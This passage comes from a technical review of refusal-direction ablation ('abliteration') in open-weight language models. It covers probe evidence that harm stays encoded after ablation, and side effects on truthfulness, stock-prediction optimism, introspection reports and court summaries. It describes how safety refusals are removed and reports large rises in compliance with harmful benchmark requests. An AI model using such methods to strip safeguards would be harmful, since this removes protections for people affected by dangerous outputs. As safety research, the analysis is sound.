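Suppose $\hat r$ is again $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and the means at a second layer differ by $d = (0, 3, 4)$. This difference has length 5 and a component of 3.2 along $\hat r$, so its cosine with $\hat r$ is 0.64. Ablation leaves $(-1.92, 3, 1.44)$, which has length 3.84, or 77% of the original distance.

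A probe trained before ablation loses more of the gap between the classes than one retrained afterward, which can align with whatever difference remains. If the older probe scores activations along $d$, it keeps only a fraction $1 - \cos^2$ of the gap, where $\cos$ is the cosine between $d$ and the ablated direction. The same fraction applies to imperfect estimates of a refusal direction.

| Cosine between $d$ and $\hat r$ | Distance between the means that remains | Gap seen by the old probe |
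|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.64 | 77% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 99% |

The last row roughly matches the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2. Even a large loss of distance between the classes may not make them harder to separate, because that also depends on how much prompts of the same kind vary. If two groups are 10 units apart and each spreads over a tenth of a unit, a probe retrained after the gap is halved can still separate them just as well.

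The formula ignores how later modules' outputs change when their input is edited. A module that used the refusal direction to amplify the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts will add less contrast, so the remaining gap will be smaller than the formula predicts. Self-repair of the kind that Prakash and colleagues observed could make the gap larger.

For this reason, when Belrose and colleagues wanted to erase a concept from a whole network, they worked through the layers in order and applied a separate eraser to the activations at each one. Ordinary abliteration removes one direction everywhere, so the algebra does not rule out a probe detecting harm at other layers and tokens.

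### Retraining a probe after removing its direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, tested whether each kind of harm has only one direction. They trained probes on the attention module outputs of Llama 3.1 8B for 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hate. Each probe learned to separate prompts of one kind from everyday Alpaca instructions. The researchers then deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were also highly accurate, both in Llama and in Qwen2 7B.

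This does not contradict the equal-means result, because Shah and colleagues deleted the vector of weights that each probe had learned, which need not be the difference between the means. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. Suppose a model writes the same yes-or-no value $y$ into two entries, so that the activation is $(y, y)$, and a probe has learned to read the first. Deleting that entry leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second entry perfectly.

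In this example, the means of the two classes differ by $(1, 1)$, and deleting that direction would have erased both copies. A learned probe is one of many ways to read the information linearly, and deleting its direction leaves the others available.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports the corresponding test with the difference in means. Llorente-Saguer subtracted that direction from stored activations in four small chat models and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The average AUC fell to 0.598. It was 0.516 and 0.540 in the two Qwen models, barely better than guessing, and averaged about 0.67 in the other two. These above-chance results do not contradict the theorem, because Llorente-Saguer trained the new probe to rank prompts correctly, which is not a convex loss, and tested it partly on benchmarks not used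 to compute the means.

His next result is closer to what abliteration does. He compared the direction measured at the post-instruction token with one measured across the request's tokens at the same layer, and found them about 73 degrees apart. After he projected out the first direction, harm was still essentially as detectable from the request's tokens. So removing a mean difference can make a probe nearly useless at the token where the difference was measured while hardly affecting a probe a few tokens earlier.

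The experiment by Shah and colleagues is weaker evidence about how the model represents harm than about the probes themselves. It used only 10 prompts for each kind of harm and 10 harmless ones. The original probes averaged 65% accuracy on prompts from other datasets, compared with 90% on held-out data from the same source. Many of them had probably learned something specific to the two datasets, such as how the prompts are phrased, and a retrained probe could pick up the same cue from another direction. The retrained probes were also linear, so their high accuracy is better evidence for additional linear directions than for the nonlinear representation that Shah and colleagues suggest.

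Shah and colleagues also deleted all 55 directions while the model ran, at the five layers where the probes had generalized best. The share of safe replies to JailbreakBench prompts barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.91. The retrained probes show that the deletion had left harm information in place, so by Jiang's argument this result does not show that the model can refuse without that information.

Jiang measured how misleading such results can be in small models that track a running state, such as the nesting depth of brackets. After he deleted one probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. He then kept deleting directions, training a new probe after each deletion, until no linear probe beat chance or he reached a fixed limit. When he removed the subspace spanned by these directions, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on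 the task. They lost less than 3% when he removed random subspaces of the same size. In some of these models, deleting a single direction had suggested that the representation hardly mattered.

Refusal ablation does change the model's behavior, but that change likewise says nothing about whether the model still encodes harm in other directions.

### Probing models that no longer refuse

Llorente-Saguer tested that directly on abliterated models that other people had published. He trained probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters: a base, a chat and an abliterated model from each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. He trained each probe on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and tested it on others, including prompts from three benchmarks not used in training. The harmless test prompts included the alarming-sounding ones from XSTest.

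The average AUC was 0.982, and in every family the abliterated model's AUC was within 0.003 of the chat model's. A probe trained on the chat model also worked on the abliterated one without retraining. These results are the broadest evidence that models still encode something about harm after they stop refusing.

The difference of 0.003 may understate how much the two kinds of model differ, because AUC hardly changes when a probe is nearly perfect. Llorente-Saguer also reports how many harmful prompts a probe catches when its cutoff allows only 1% false alarms. The table gives both measures for simpler difference-in-means probes, at the layer that worked best in each family's base model. The values follow from his figures for transferring probes between models.

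| Family | AUC, chat | AUC, abliterated | Caught at 1% false alarms, chat | Caught at 1% false alarms, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 64.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 82.1% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 82.7% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 75.1% | 71.2% |

In all four families, the probe caught fewer harmful prompts in the abliterated model at the strict cutoff. These drops don't prove that ablation damaged the representation of harm, because the figures are noisy when the cutoff depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, and the layer was not the best one for every model. But in Llama 3.2, the share caught fell by 12.5 points while the AUC stayed the same to three decimals, so a stable AUC can't rule out some damage either.

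The choice of tokens also made success likely. Llorente-Saguer gave the models raw prompts without a chat template, because base models have none, and took the largest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens. Refusal directions usually come from the end of the template. The two directions are 73 degrees apart, so by the formula ablation should leave about 96% of the distance between the harmful and harmless means. The result fits the prediction that harm remains encoded at the request's own tokens, but it doesn't show what happens at the post-instruction token, where ablation removes the most.

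His earlier paper, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, did use activations from the last token of the prompt. Its detector is fitted only to 200 safe prompts. It scores a new prompt by how unusual the angle is between that prompt's activation and the main direction of variation among the safe prompts' activations. The detector separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.950 in the Qwen3.5 chat model and 0.952 in its abliterated version. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the AUCs were 0.942 and 0.937. The detector also separated the harmful prompts perfectly from XSTest's harmless ones in every model.

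A perfect score on a task this hard is suspicious, and punctuation may explain it. In the later paper, Llorente-Saguer warns that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which he used in both papers, all end with a full stop, while Alpaca instructions usually don't. He found that punctuation alone nearly separates the two sets, so he removed it. XSTest consists largely of questions, which end with a question mark. In the earlier experiment, the last token could therefore have revealed the source of a prompt regardless of whether the model recognized harm, and ablation would not have changed that. The later result is more reliable because the final punctuation was removed.

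By contrast, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that when a small ablated model answered harmful prompts, those prompts had moved toward the harmless ones by the time the model had written part of its reply.

### What harm probes detect

All of this assumes that a harm probe detects harm. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) examined that assumption in unablated models. He trained probes on four Llama and Qwen base models using XSTest, then applied them unchanged to models trained from those base models.

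The probes beat a classifier given only the prompt's text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on held-out groups of XSTest prompts. Both the harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest contain alarming words, so the probes must have detected something beyond vocabulary. On a second collection, drawn mostly from the OR-Bench benchmark, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Some of these false alarms may come from a badly placed cutoff, since it was learned on XSTest. But that can't explain the smaller advantage in AUC, which does not depend on a cutoff. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

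This is a serious problem for ablated models because ablation leaves the words of a prompt unchanged. A probe that responds to alarming vocabulary should work about as well afterward as before, even if the model has lost whatever distinguishes a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. A fair test needs prompts matched in wording and a text-only classifier for comparison. Llorente-Saguer's use of XSTest prompts partly meets this need, but the rest of his harmless prompts were everyday instructions that look nothing like requests for help with a crime.

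A probe's success also doesn't depend much on safety training, so it is weak evidence that such training leaves a durable mark. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), researchers fine-tuned chat models on harmful examples and then applied probes trained before the fine-tuning. In the Llama models, the old probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.892 to 0.997. But the base models, which had no safety training, separated the same prompts with an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models. A classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84.

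Most of what a probe finds in an ablated model may therefore date from pre-training, as Weng and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models also suggests. The probe would probably have succeeded even without safety training, so its success is not evidence that ablation left the effects of that training intact.

### Moral content and moral judgment before and after

Measuring what the model can still do with the information avoids some of these problems. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson tested three chat models before and after ablation, using probes and the models' own answers. He removed each model's refusal direction by weight orthogonalization, but only in the attention and MLP modules of one chosen layer.

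For the probes, he used texts with and without moral content, such as a sentence about a shopper who returns extra change and one about a shopper who just counts it. For the answers, he gave the models 48 scenarios and had them choose a moral verdict from fixed options. He measured refusal on a separate set of harmful requests.

| Measure | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
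| Refusal rate, before | 0.575 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Refusal rate, after | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.475 |
| Moral-content probe accuracy, before and after | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moral judgment accuracy, before | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Moral judgment accuracy, after | 0.79 | 0.812 | 0.604 |

OLMo and Qwen stopped refusing entirely, and their judgment changed on only two or three scenarios out of 48. Llama still refused almost half of the requests, yet it judged seven fewer scenarios correctly. This damage was specific to the refusal direction, since Llama's accuracy stayed at about 0.747, with a spread of 0.007, when random directions of the same size were removed, and at 0.75 when a direction for the assistant's tone of voice was removed.

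When Reblitz-Richardson applied the edit to Llama at half strength, judgment accuracy had already fallen by 0.083, or four of the 48 scenarios, while the refusal rate was still 0.90. So the drop was also not a side effect of answering more requests. Its size is uncertain because the sample is small, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.17.

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to what refusal depends on in each model. He took pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied activations from one to the other. He then repeated this with only the part of the activations that carries moral content, and measured how much of the effect remained. At layer 12 in Llama, that part reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. At the same layer in OLMo, it reproduced 43% and 53%.

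On his account, refusal in OLMo responds mainly to a narrow signal of harm, while refusal in Llama draws on moral content broadly. The direction extracted from Llama therefore contains moral content, and deleting it impairs moral judgment. He adds that refusal in Llama is determined at a layer before the point where he measured the direction.

The explanation is plausible, but another of his measurements complicates it. At the token just before the reply, he compared each model's refusal direction with a direction for approving or disapproving moral verdicts. The cosine was 0.08 in Llama, 0.10 in OLMo and 0.32 in Qwen. If direct overlap at that token caused the damage, Qwen should have been damaged most and Llama least. The damage in Llama must arise either at earlier tokens or because later layers compute something different from the edited input. The models also differ in size, data and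 training, so what refusal draws on is only one of several possible reasons for the difference in damage.

The probes' perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. In OLMo, the refusal direction has a projection of only 0.10 onto the space of moral directions. By the formula, deleting it should leave at least 99.5% of any difference within that space, so the probes were almost certain to succeed. Some of the information could also be lost without lowering a probe's accuracy below 100%. Reblitz-Richardson edited only one layer and left the others able to write along the direction, so the experiment can't show what survives the usual edit of the whole model.

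Another of his tests on OLMo shows how much the form of the edit matters. He deleted the refusal direction from the residual stream after layer 16, at every token, instead of editing the weights. The refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 harmful requests, the model now refused 33 that it had answered before, and 17 that it had refused now got a reply that did not begin with a refusal. Moral judgment stayed at about 0.75. So an experimenter who deletes a direction at one layer can't assume that the results come from a model that no longer refuses.

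Moral content also differs from harmfulness. The sentence about the honest shopper has moral content but is harmless, and a probe can pick it out even if it can't detect a request for malware. Reblitz-Richardson found that about three-quarters of what drives refusal in OLMo lies outside the moral directions he measured. A model could keep all of its moral knowledge and still lose the part that identifies harmful requests.

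### Encoding harm and using it

Llama's results show why a probe can't determine what an ablated model has lost. The probes read moral content from it perfectly, yet the model judged moral scenarios less accurately than before. The information was encoded, but it may not have reached the answer. Or the edit may have pushed the model toward one of the fixed options whatever the scenario, which would lower its accuracy without affecting its judgment. Breaking down the errors by option would help distinguish these explanations.

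A model can also stop using information that a probe can still read. Suppose a later module responds when a component exceeds 5, and ablation lowers that component from 6 to 4 on harmful requests and from 2 to 0 on harmless ones. A probe separates the two kinds with the same AUC as before, but the module no longer responds to either. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* warns of this problem in fine-tuned models, where AUC cannot detect a shift that moves all the scores past a fixed threshold.

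Refusal rates are no more helpful than probes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which concerns harmful requests written in code or cipher, points out that a change in refusals might mean that the model represents harm less well, or that it represents harm as before but fails to act on it. The first problem calls for more or better safety training, and the second for a repair to the step that turns recognition into refusal.

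Where ablation works, the model no longer uses the information to refuse. It might still use it to add a warning, answer cautiously, or correctly identify a request as dangerous when asked. When Liu and colleagues disabled neurons instead of a direction, such warnings replaced many stock refusals, and they would be worth counting after direction ablation too.

The most direct test is to run the reply inversion task with swapped answers on an ablated model. This would show whether the information can affect the model's answer, but not whether it affects ordinary replies, because a question about harm may prompt the model to compute something it otherwise would not.

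An experimenter could test whether the ablated model uses the remaining harm information in ordinary replies by erasing that information. Following Jiang's procedure, the experimenter would delete directions from the ablated model until a retrained probe fails at every layer and token, then check whether warnings disappear or harm judgments get worse. Deleting that many directions does damage in itself, so the experimenter would also need to delete random subspaces of the same size for comparison. If the replies change much more when the harm information is erased than when random subspaces are deleted, the ablated model was still using what the probes had found.

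| Measurement on the ablated model | Harm information lost | Encoded but not used | Encoded and still used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained probe, prompts matched in wording | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harm judgments, with the answers swapped | Fail | Fail | Succeed |
| Erase the remaining harm information | No specific change | No specific change | Judgments or replies change |

Activation patching would be a gentler test. In the ablated model, the experimenter would copy the harm component from the tokens of a harmful request to those of a harmless request with nearly the same wording. If the output then contains a warning about the harmless request or describes it as dangerous, the component still has an effect.

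Reblitz-Richardson's judgment test comes closest to the second row of the table. It suggests that OLMo and Qwen can still use moral information when a question requires it, and that Llama can do so less well. Testing the same ability for harm would require several hundred harmful and harmless requests instead of 48 moral scenarios, and models with the direction removed from every layer.

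## What else changes when the direction is removed

Llama's loss of moral judgment is an off-target effect, a change that ablation causes in behavior other than refusal. Arditi and colleagues found little change in MMLU, ARC and GSM8K scores, and concluded that an edited model keeps its original capabilities. In later experiments, edited models were less truthful, more optimistic or more forthcoming. Both findings can be right, because the benchmarks test what a model can do, while the later experiments mostly measured what it tends to do when it could answer in several ways.

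### TruthfulQA

Arditi and colleagues' edited models did consistently worse on only one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. All 13 lost accuracy on it. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points, and the smallest lost more.

| Family | Loss in the smallest model | Loss in the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.6 (1.8B) | 1.4 (72B) |
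| Yi | 5.9 (6B) | 3.5 (34B) |
| Gemma | 5.4 (2B) | 2.4 (7B) |
| Llama 2 | 3.7 (7B) | 1.0 (70B) |
| Llama 3 | 3.4 (8B) | 2.3 (70B) |

Larger models do not generally lose less. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated difference-in-means directions in Qwen 2.5, the 1.5B model lost 3.6 points and the 14B model lost 7.5. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating refusal in Llama 3.3 70B lowered its TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points, but changed its scores on MMLU and on tests of common sense and instruction following by at most 0.7 points.

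Part of the drop in scores is avoidable. In the seven models Wollschläger and colleagues tested, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered scores by an average of 5.6 points, while ablating a direction found by gradient search lowered them by 3.1. Per model, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimized direction, ranging from 10% smaller in Qwen 2.5 3B to 61% smaller in Qwen 2.5 14B. Both kinds of direction stopped refusals about equally well, so a weaker edit does not explain the smaller drop.

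A model can score lower on TruthfulQA without becoming less truthful in general. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that many of the benchmark's questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. They asked Llama 3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model rejected the premise, while the edited model said there was no definitive proof but then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth. Rejecting a false premise resembles refusing because in both cases the model declines to give what the user asked for.

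The usual scoring is also a poor guide to what a model would write. It measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers in a fixed list, and people can often rule out the false ones from their wording alone. A 2026 forum post reports a test in which three models instead answered 790 of the questions in their own words, before and after a carefully chosen ablation. An answer counted as false only if two judge models agreed that it contained a falsehood.

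| Model | False answers, original | False answers, ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.5% | 30.8% |

After ablation, 115 of Qwen's answers changed from true to false and only 20 changed from false to true, so chance does not explain the increase in false answers. Sensitive subjects do not fully explain it either. For example, the original Qwen answered that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the ablated one confidently named a composer. Ablation made Qwen less truthful, even if only because the model became more willing to give an answer.

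The author concluded that Qwen still represented which answers were true, because a probe distinguished true answers from false ones about as well after ablation (0.867) as before (0.873). As with the harm probes, stable accuracy doesn't rule out some damage to the representation.

The Gemma result is the most surprising. The model's written answers became no less truthful in the forum experiment, although Wollschläger and colleagues measured a loss of 8.3 points in the same model on the multiple-choice version, the largest in their study. The reason is unclear because the two experiments used different edits and scoring, but a multiple-choice loss clearly can't replace a count of false statements. The forum results are also limited because they come from one edit per model and the judges agreed only imperfectly with human labels.

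### Stock-market decisions

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes on a task with no obvious connection to refusal. The models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall the following week. Fafuła gave the original and abliterated versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B the same analyst reports and debate transcripts. Each version made five predictions per stock each week for 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused. Weekly price movements are almost random, so a consistent difference between two versions reflects inclination rather than skill.

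| Change after ablation | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Words of concession per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |

The shift toward optimism is the strongest result. Fafuła registered the hypothesis before collecting the data, and the shift appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family. A rising market cannot explain it, because both versions were tested on the same market, and the ablated versions were also more optimistic in weeks when prices fell.

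The drop in words expressing uncertainty is weaker evidence. The words come from a sentence in which each model had to argue against its own decision, and Fafuła chose the list of words to count only after the run. When he also counted concessions such as "although" and "despite", the total rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen.

The ablated models also wrote longer sentences, which can lower the rate without removing any expression of doubt. If Gemma's sentences originally averaged 20 words, adding four neutral words to each would lower the rate from 3.68 to 3.07. Qwen's sentences grew by about seven words, but this could explain its much larger drop only if they were originally four or five words long.

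Confidence rose in Qwen and fell by less than 0.01 in Gemma. Fafuła argues that this rules out a general loss of inhibition, which should have raised confidence in both families. His argument depends heavily on Gemma's small decrease. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or below did rise from 16% to 30%, but he chose that cutoff after seeing the data. The safer conclusion is that Qwen became noticeably more confident and Gemma did not.

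Fafuła checked the software unusually carefully. He confirmed that both versions of each model received the same tokens, and found that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it with the right template. In an earlier pilot, which compared models compressed in different ways, ablation had seemed to remove low-confidence answers. The clean comparison showed the opposite in Gemma. Differences between two downloaded files can evidently be mistaken for an effect of ablation.

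Fafuła did not test models with random directions removed, and both abliterated models came from one publisher, whose exact procedure is not public. He also used only one task, one role and one language, Polish. The results are good evidence that these two edited models are more optimistic than the originals, but weaker evidence that deleting a refusal direction always has this effect.

The differences may not be pure side effects, even though the original models never refused. Fafuła also argues that they must be, because there was no refusal behavior to remove, but ablation shifts the activations even on requests that a model answers. A signal too weak to cause a refusal might still make a model cautious, and financial predictions are a likely place for that. Joad and colleagues' prompts included requests for unqualified professional advice, which models often decline.

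### Detecting injected concepts

Ablation can also make a model report things it otherwise denies. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They told the model this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In control trials, they injected nothing.

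| Gemma 3 27B | Original | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection when there was one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reported it and named the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reported an injection when there was none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Four other models gave similar results. The researchers think that training teaches chat models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that ablation removes this denial. To test this, they fine-tuned models to affirm having thoughts, and detection rose substantially without any ablation.

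The ablated model may be no better at sensing an injection and only readier to report one. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever some internal evidence passes a threshold, and that this evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both kinds of trial. The distance between the two distributions, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-positive rate})$$

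where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The ablated model's rates give $0.35 - (-1.45) = 1.8$. If the original model had the same $d'$ and a detection rate of 10.8%, its false-positive rate would be about 0.1%, which is hard to tell apart from the reported 0.0%. A lower threshold could therefore account for almost the whole change.

The main direction that distinguishes the concepts Gemma detects from those it misses is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09), so ablation probably does not act on the evidence itself.

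Ablation also did not return Gemma to its state before chat training. The base model reported an injected concept in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, whereas the ablated chat model still distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one. The ablated model became incoherent when the researchers injected concepts more strongly, so these figures come from a weaker injection than they used in most of their experiments.

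### Summaries of criminal cases

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use locally run models to translate and summarize rulings, which routinely describe violent and sexual offenses. These descriptions trigger refusals and content warnings. Wuhrmann and colleagues wanted a model that could work for the court, and they tested Llama 3.3 70B on 5,200 prompts built from 100 of the most severe passages. Ablation reduced refusals from 6.8% to zero and warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%.

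Removing the direction also seems to have changed the content of the summaries. A judge model flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries as sanitized, meaning they left out or softened explicit details, compared with only 3.7% of the ablated model's. The researchers also read some of the summaries and found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offense that the ablated model kept. If these findings are right, the original model was leaving out information even when it did not refuse, which counting refusals would not reveal.

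The figures are rough because they come from a single judge, and three judges who labeled the same kind of summary agreed poorly, with a kappa of about 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Longer summaries also omit less, and a court IT specialist who tried the ablated model found it more verbose, so some of the drop may come from length alone.

Another bias has the opposite effect. The judge could not flag a refusal as sanitized, and the original model refused 7.2% of the summary requests. The ablated model also summarized those passages, so it had more opportunities to sanitize.

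The edit also made Llama comply with more requests outside the court's work. Wuhrmann and colleagues chose it using 50 requests that Llama had refused, but the share of HarmBench requests Llama complied with rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

### Careless edits, mixed directions and suppressed behavior

One explanation for off-target effects is careless editing. Another 2026 forum post tests this explanation by comparing two abliterated versions of Qwen3.5 27B. One is a popular version from the publisher whose models Fafuła studied. The publisher describes its method as crude. The method takes a direction from one preset position in the model and does not check what else the edit changes. The post's author made the other version with Arditi and colleagues' procedure, which does check for such changes.

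| Version of Qwen3.5 27B | Refused, of 39 requests | Correct on TruthfulQA, of 817 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | 329 |
| Careless edit | 7 | 282 |
| Careful edit | 0 | 288 |

The careful edit saved only six of the 47 questions lost with the careless one, although it removed more refusals. The author had predicted that carelessness would account for about three quarters of the loss. On the version of the test that measures the probability of true answers, the score fell 6.2 points with the careful edit and 7.0 with the careless one.

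The experiment shows that choosing carefully among difference-in-means candidates did not help much in this model. It does not support the author's broader conclusion that most of the loss is intrinsic to ablation, because both edits removed a difference-in-means direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the loss by searching for a different kind of direction. We also don't know whether carelessness contributed to the optimism in Fafuła's models, because nobody has repeated his task with a careful edit.

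A second explanation is that the deleted direction mixes refusal with other concepts. For example, harmful requests may well call for more skepticism than requests for recipes, and difference-in-means would capture that contrast too. Optimized directions stopped refusals equally well and did less damage, which supports this explanation.

In the first forum experiment, the model's preferences shifted toward the false answers by a roughly constant amount. The mixture therefore does not seem to work by erasing part of the model's signal for truth, which would shrink each preference for a true answer in proportion to its strength. Ablation could cause a constant shift if it moves every activation a similar distance along a direction that affects both refusal and the choice of answer.

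The third explanation is that refusal training had suppressed the other behavior and ablation releases it. This fits the introspection results best, because fine-tuning against the denial had a similar effect. It also fits the sanitized summaries. The TruthfulQA results offer some support too, since Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards also lowered its score.

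Optimism about stocks is harder to explain this way, unless the original models were being cautious. Alternatively, ablation may make models more inclined to say yes in general. Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal direction made a model agree that harmless requests were harmful. A similar tendency could make an ablated model accept a false premise, report an injected thought or agree that a stock will rise. Fafuła acknowledges that his result may reflect general positivity. An experimenter could check by asking whether a stock will rise in half the prompts and whether it will fall in the other half. An optimistic model would answer "no" more often to the second question, while an agreeable one would answer "yes" more often to both.

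The three explanations make different predictions about which changes to the procedure would remove an off-target effect.

| Test | Careless editing | Mixed direction | Suppressed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the edit with careful checks | Effect shrinks | Effect mostly remains | Effect remains |
| Use a purer direction that stops refusals equally well | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks | Effect remains |
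| Stop refusals by fine-tuning instead | No such effect | No such effect | Similar effect |

On current evidence, carelessness explains little of the TruthfulQA loss in Qwen3.5. A mixed direction explains part of the loss in most of Wollschläger and colleagues' models, and suppression best explains the change in introspection. There is no reason to expect all the off-target effects to share one cause, or to have the same cause in every model.

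### What a small divergence can hide

The careful edit of Qwen3.5 had a KL divergence of only 0.034 on harmless prompts, but the ablated model's rate of false answers was 12 percentage points higher. Wuhrmann and colleagues also selected their edit for a low divergence, and their model's TruthfulQA score still fell by 7.1 points.

An average divergence can hide a large change on a few prompts. Suppose an edit produces a divergence of 0.01 on 99 of 100 prompts and 1.76 on the other, as in the earlier example of two swapped probabilities. The average is $(99 \times 0.01 + 1.76)/100 = 0.0275$, which is lower than the average for the careful Qwen edit.

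Even on the right prompts, a small divergence leaves room for a large change when the model is undecided. If the original model predicts a rise and a fall with equal probability, and the edited model predicts a rise 62.8% of the time, the divergence is

$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.628} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.372} \approx 0.034$$

This shift of 12.8 points is about as large as the one in Gemma 4. If the model always gives its most probable answer, an even smaller change can reverse its choice. Moving the probability of the true answer from 0.55 to 0.45 does this with a divergence of only 0.02.

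The measurement may also cover too little of the reply. Arditi and colleagues measured divergence only at the last position before the reply, which determines its first token. For a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the divergences at each token add up:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y_{1:n}) \parallel Q(y_{1:n})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \parallel Q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

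A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over a 300-token reply. The edited model is then typically about $e^3$, or 20, times less likely to produce the original model's reply than the original model is. A difference of that size could easily include a gradual drift in tone or caution.

Requiring a low divergence is still useful for rejecting edits that do obvious damage. But to detect an off-target effect, an experimenter has to measure the specific behavior on prompts where it could change.

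### Controls for off-target effects

Any edit disturbs a model somewhat, so experimenters need to compare ablation of the refusal direction with equally large edits in other directions. Ablating a random direction is usually too small an edit. In Llama 2, activations for answered requests have an average cosine of −0.14 with the refusal direction and typically only about 0.016 with a random one, so ablating the refusal direction moves them about nine times as far. A fairer control subtracts a random vector with the same length as the component that ablation removes at that token.

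The experimenter should also remove directions that carry some other meaning. The model may not use random directions at all, so if removing them does no harm, that does not show that the refusal direction is special. For this reason, Reblitz-Richardson included a direction for tone of voice in a test of moral judgment, and removing it left Llama's judgment intact.

A single edit is not enough either, because two edits that both stop refusals can have different side effects. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, even the effect on refusal depended on the type of edit. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4 refused slightly more often than the older Gemma model that Young compared it with, but after an edit that does not use directions, it refused 26.0 points less often. A convincing study of optimism or truthfulness would use several edits, made from different prompts and preferably by different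 people, and report how much the effect varies between them. It would also run every version with the same chat template and numerical precision, so that ablation is the only difference.

Varying the strength of the edit would help separate an off-target effect from the loss of refusal, as it did for Llama's moral judgment. If optimism rose before refusals fell, the drop in refusals could not have caused the rise.
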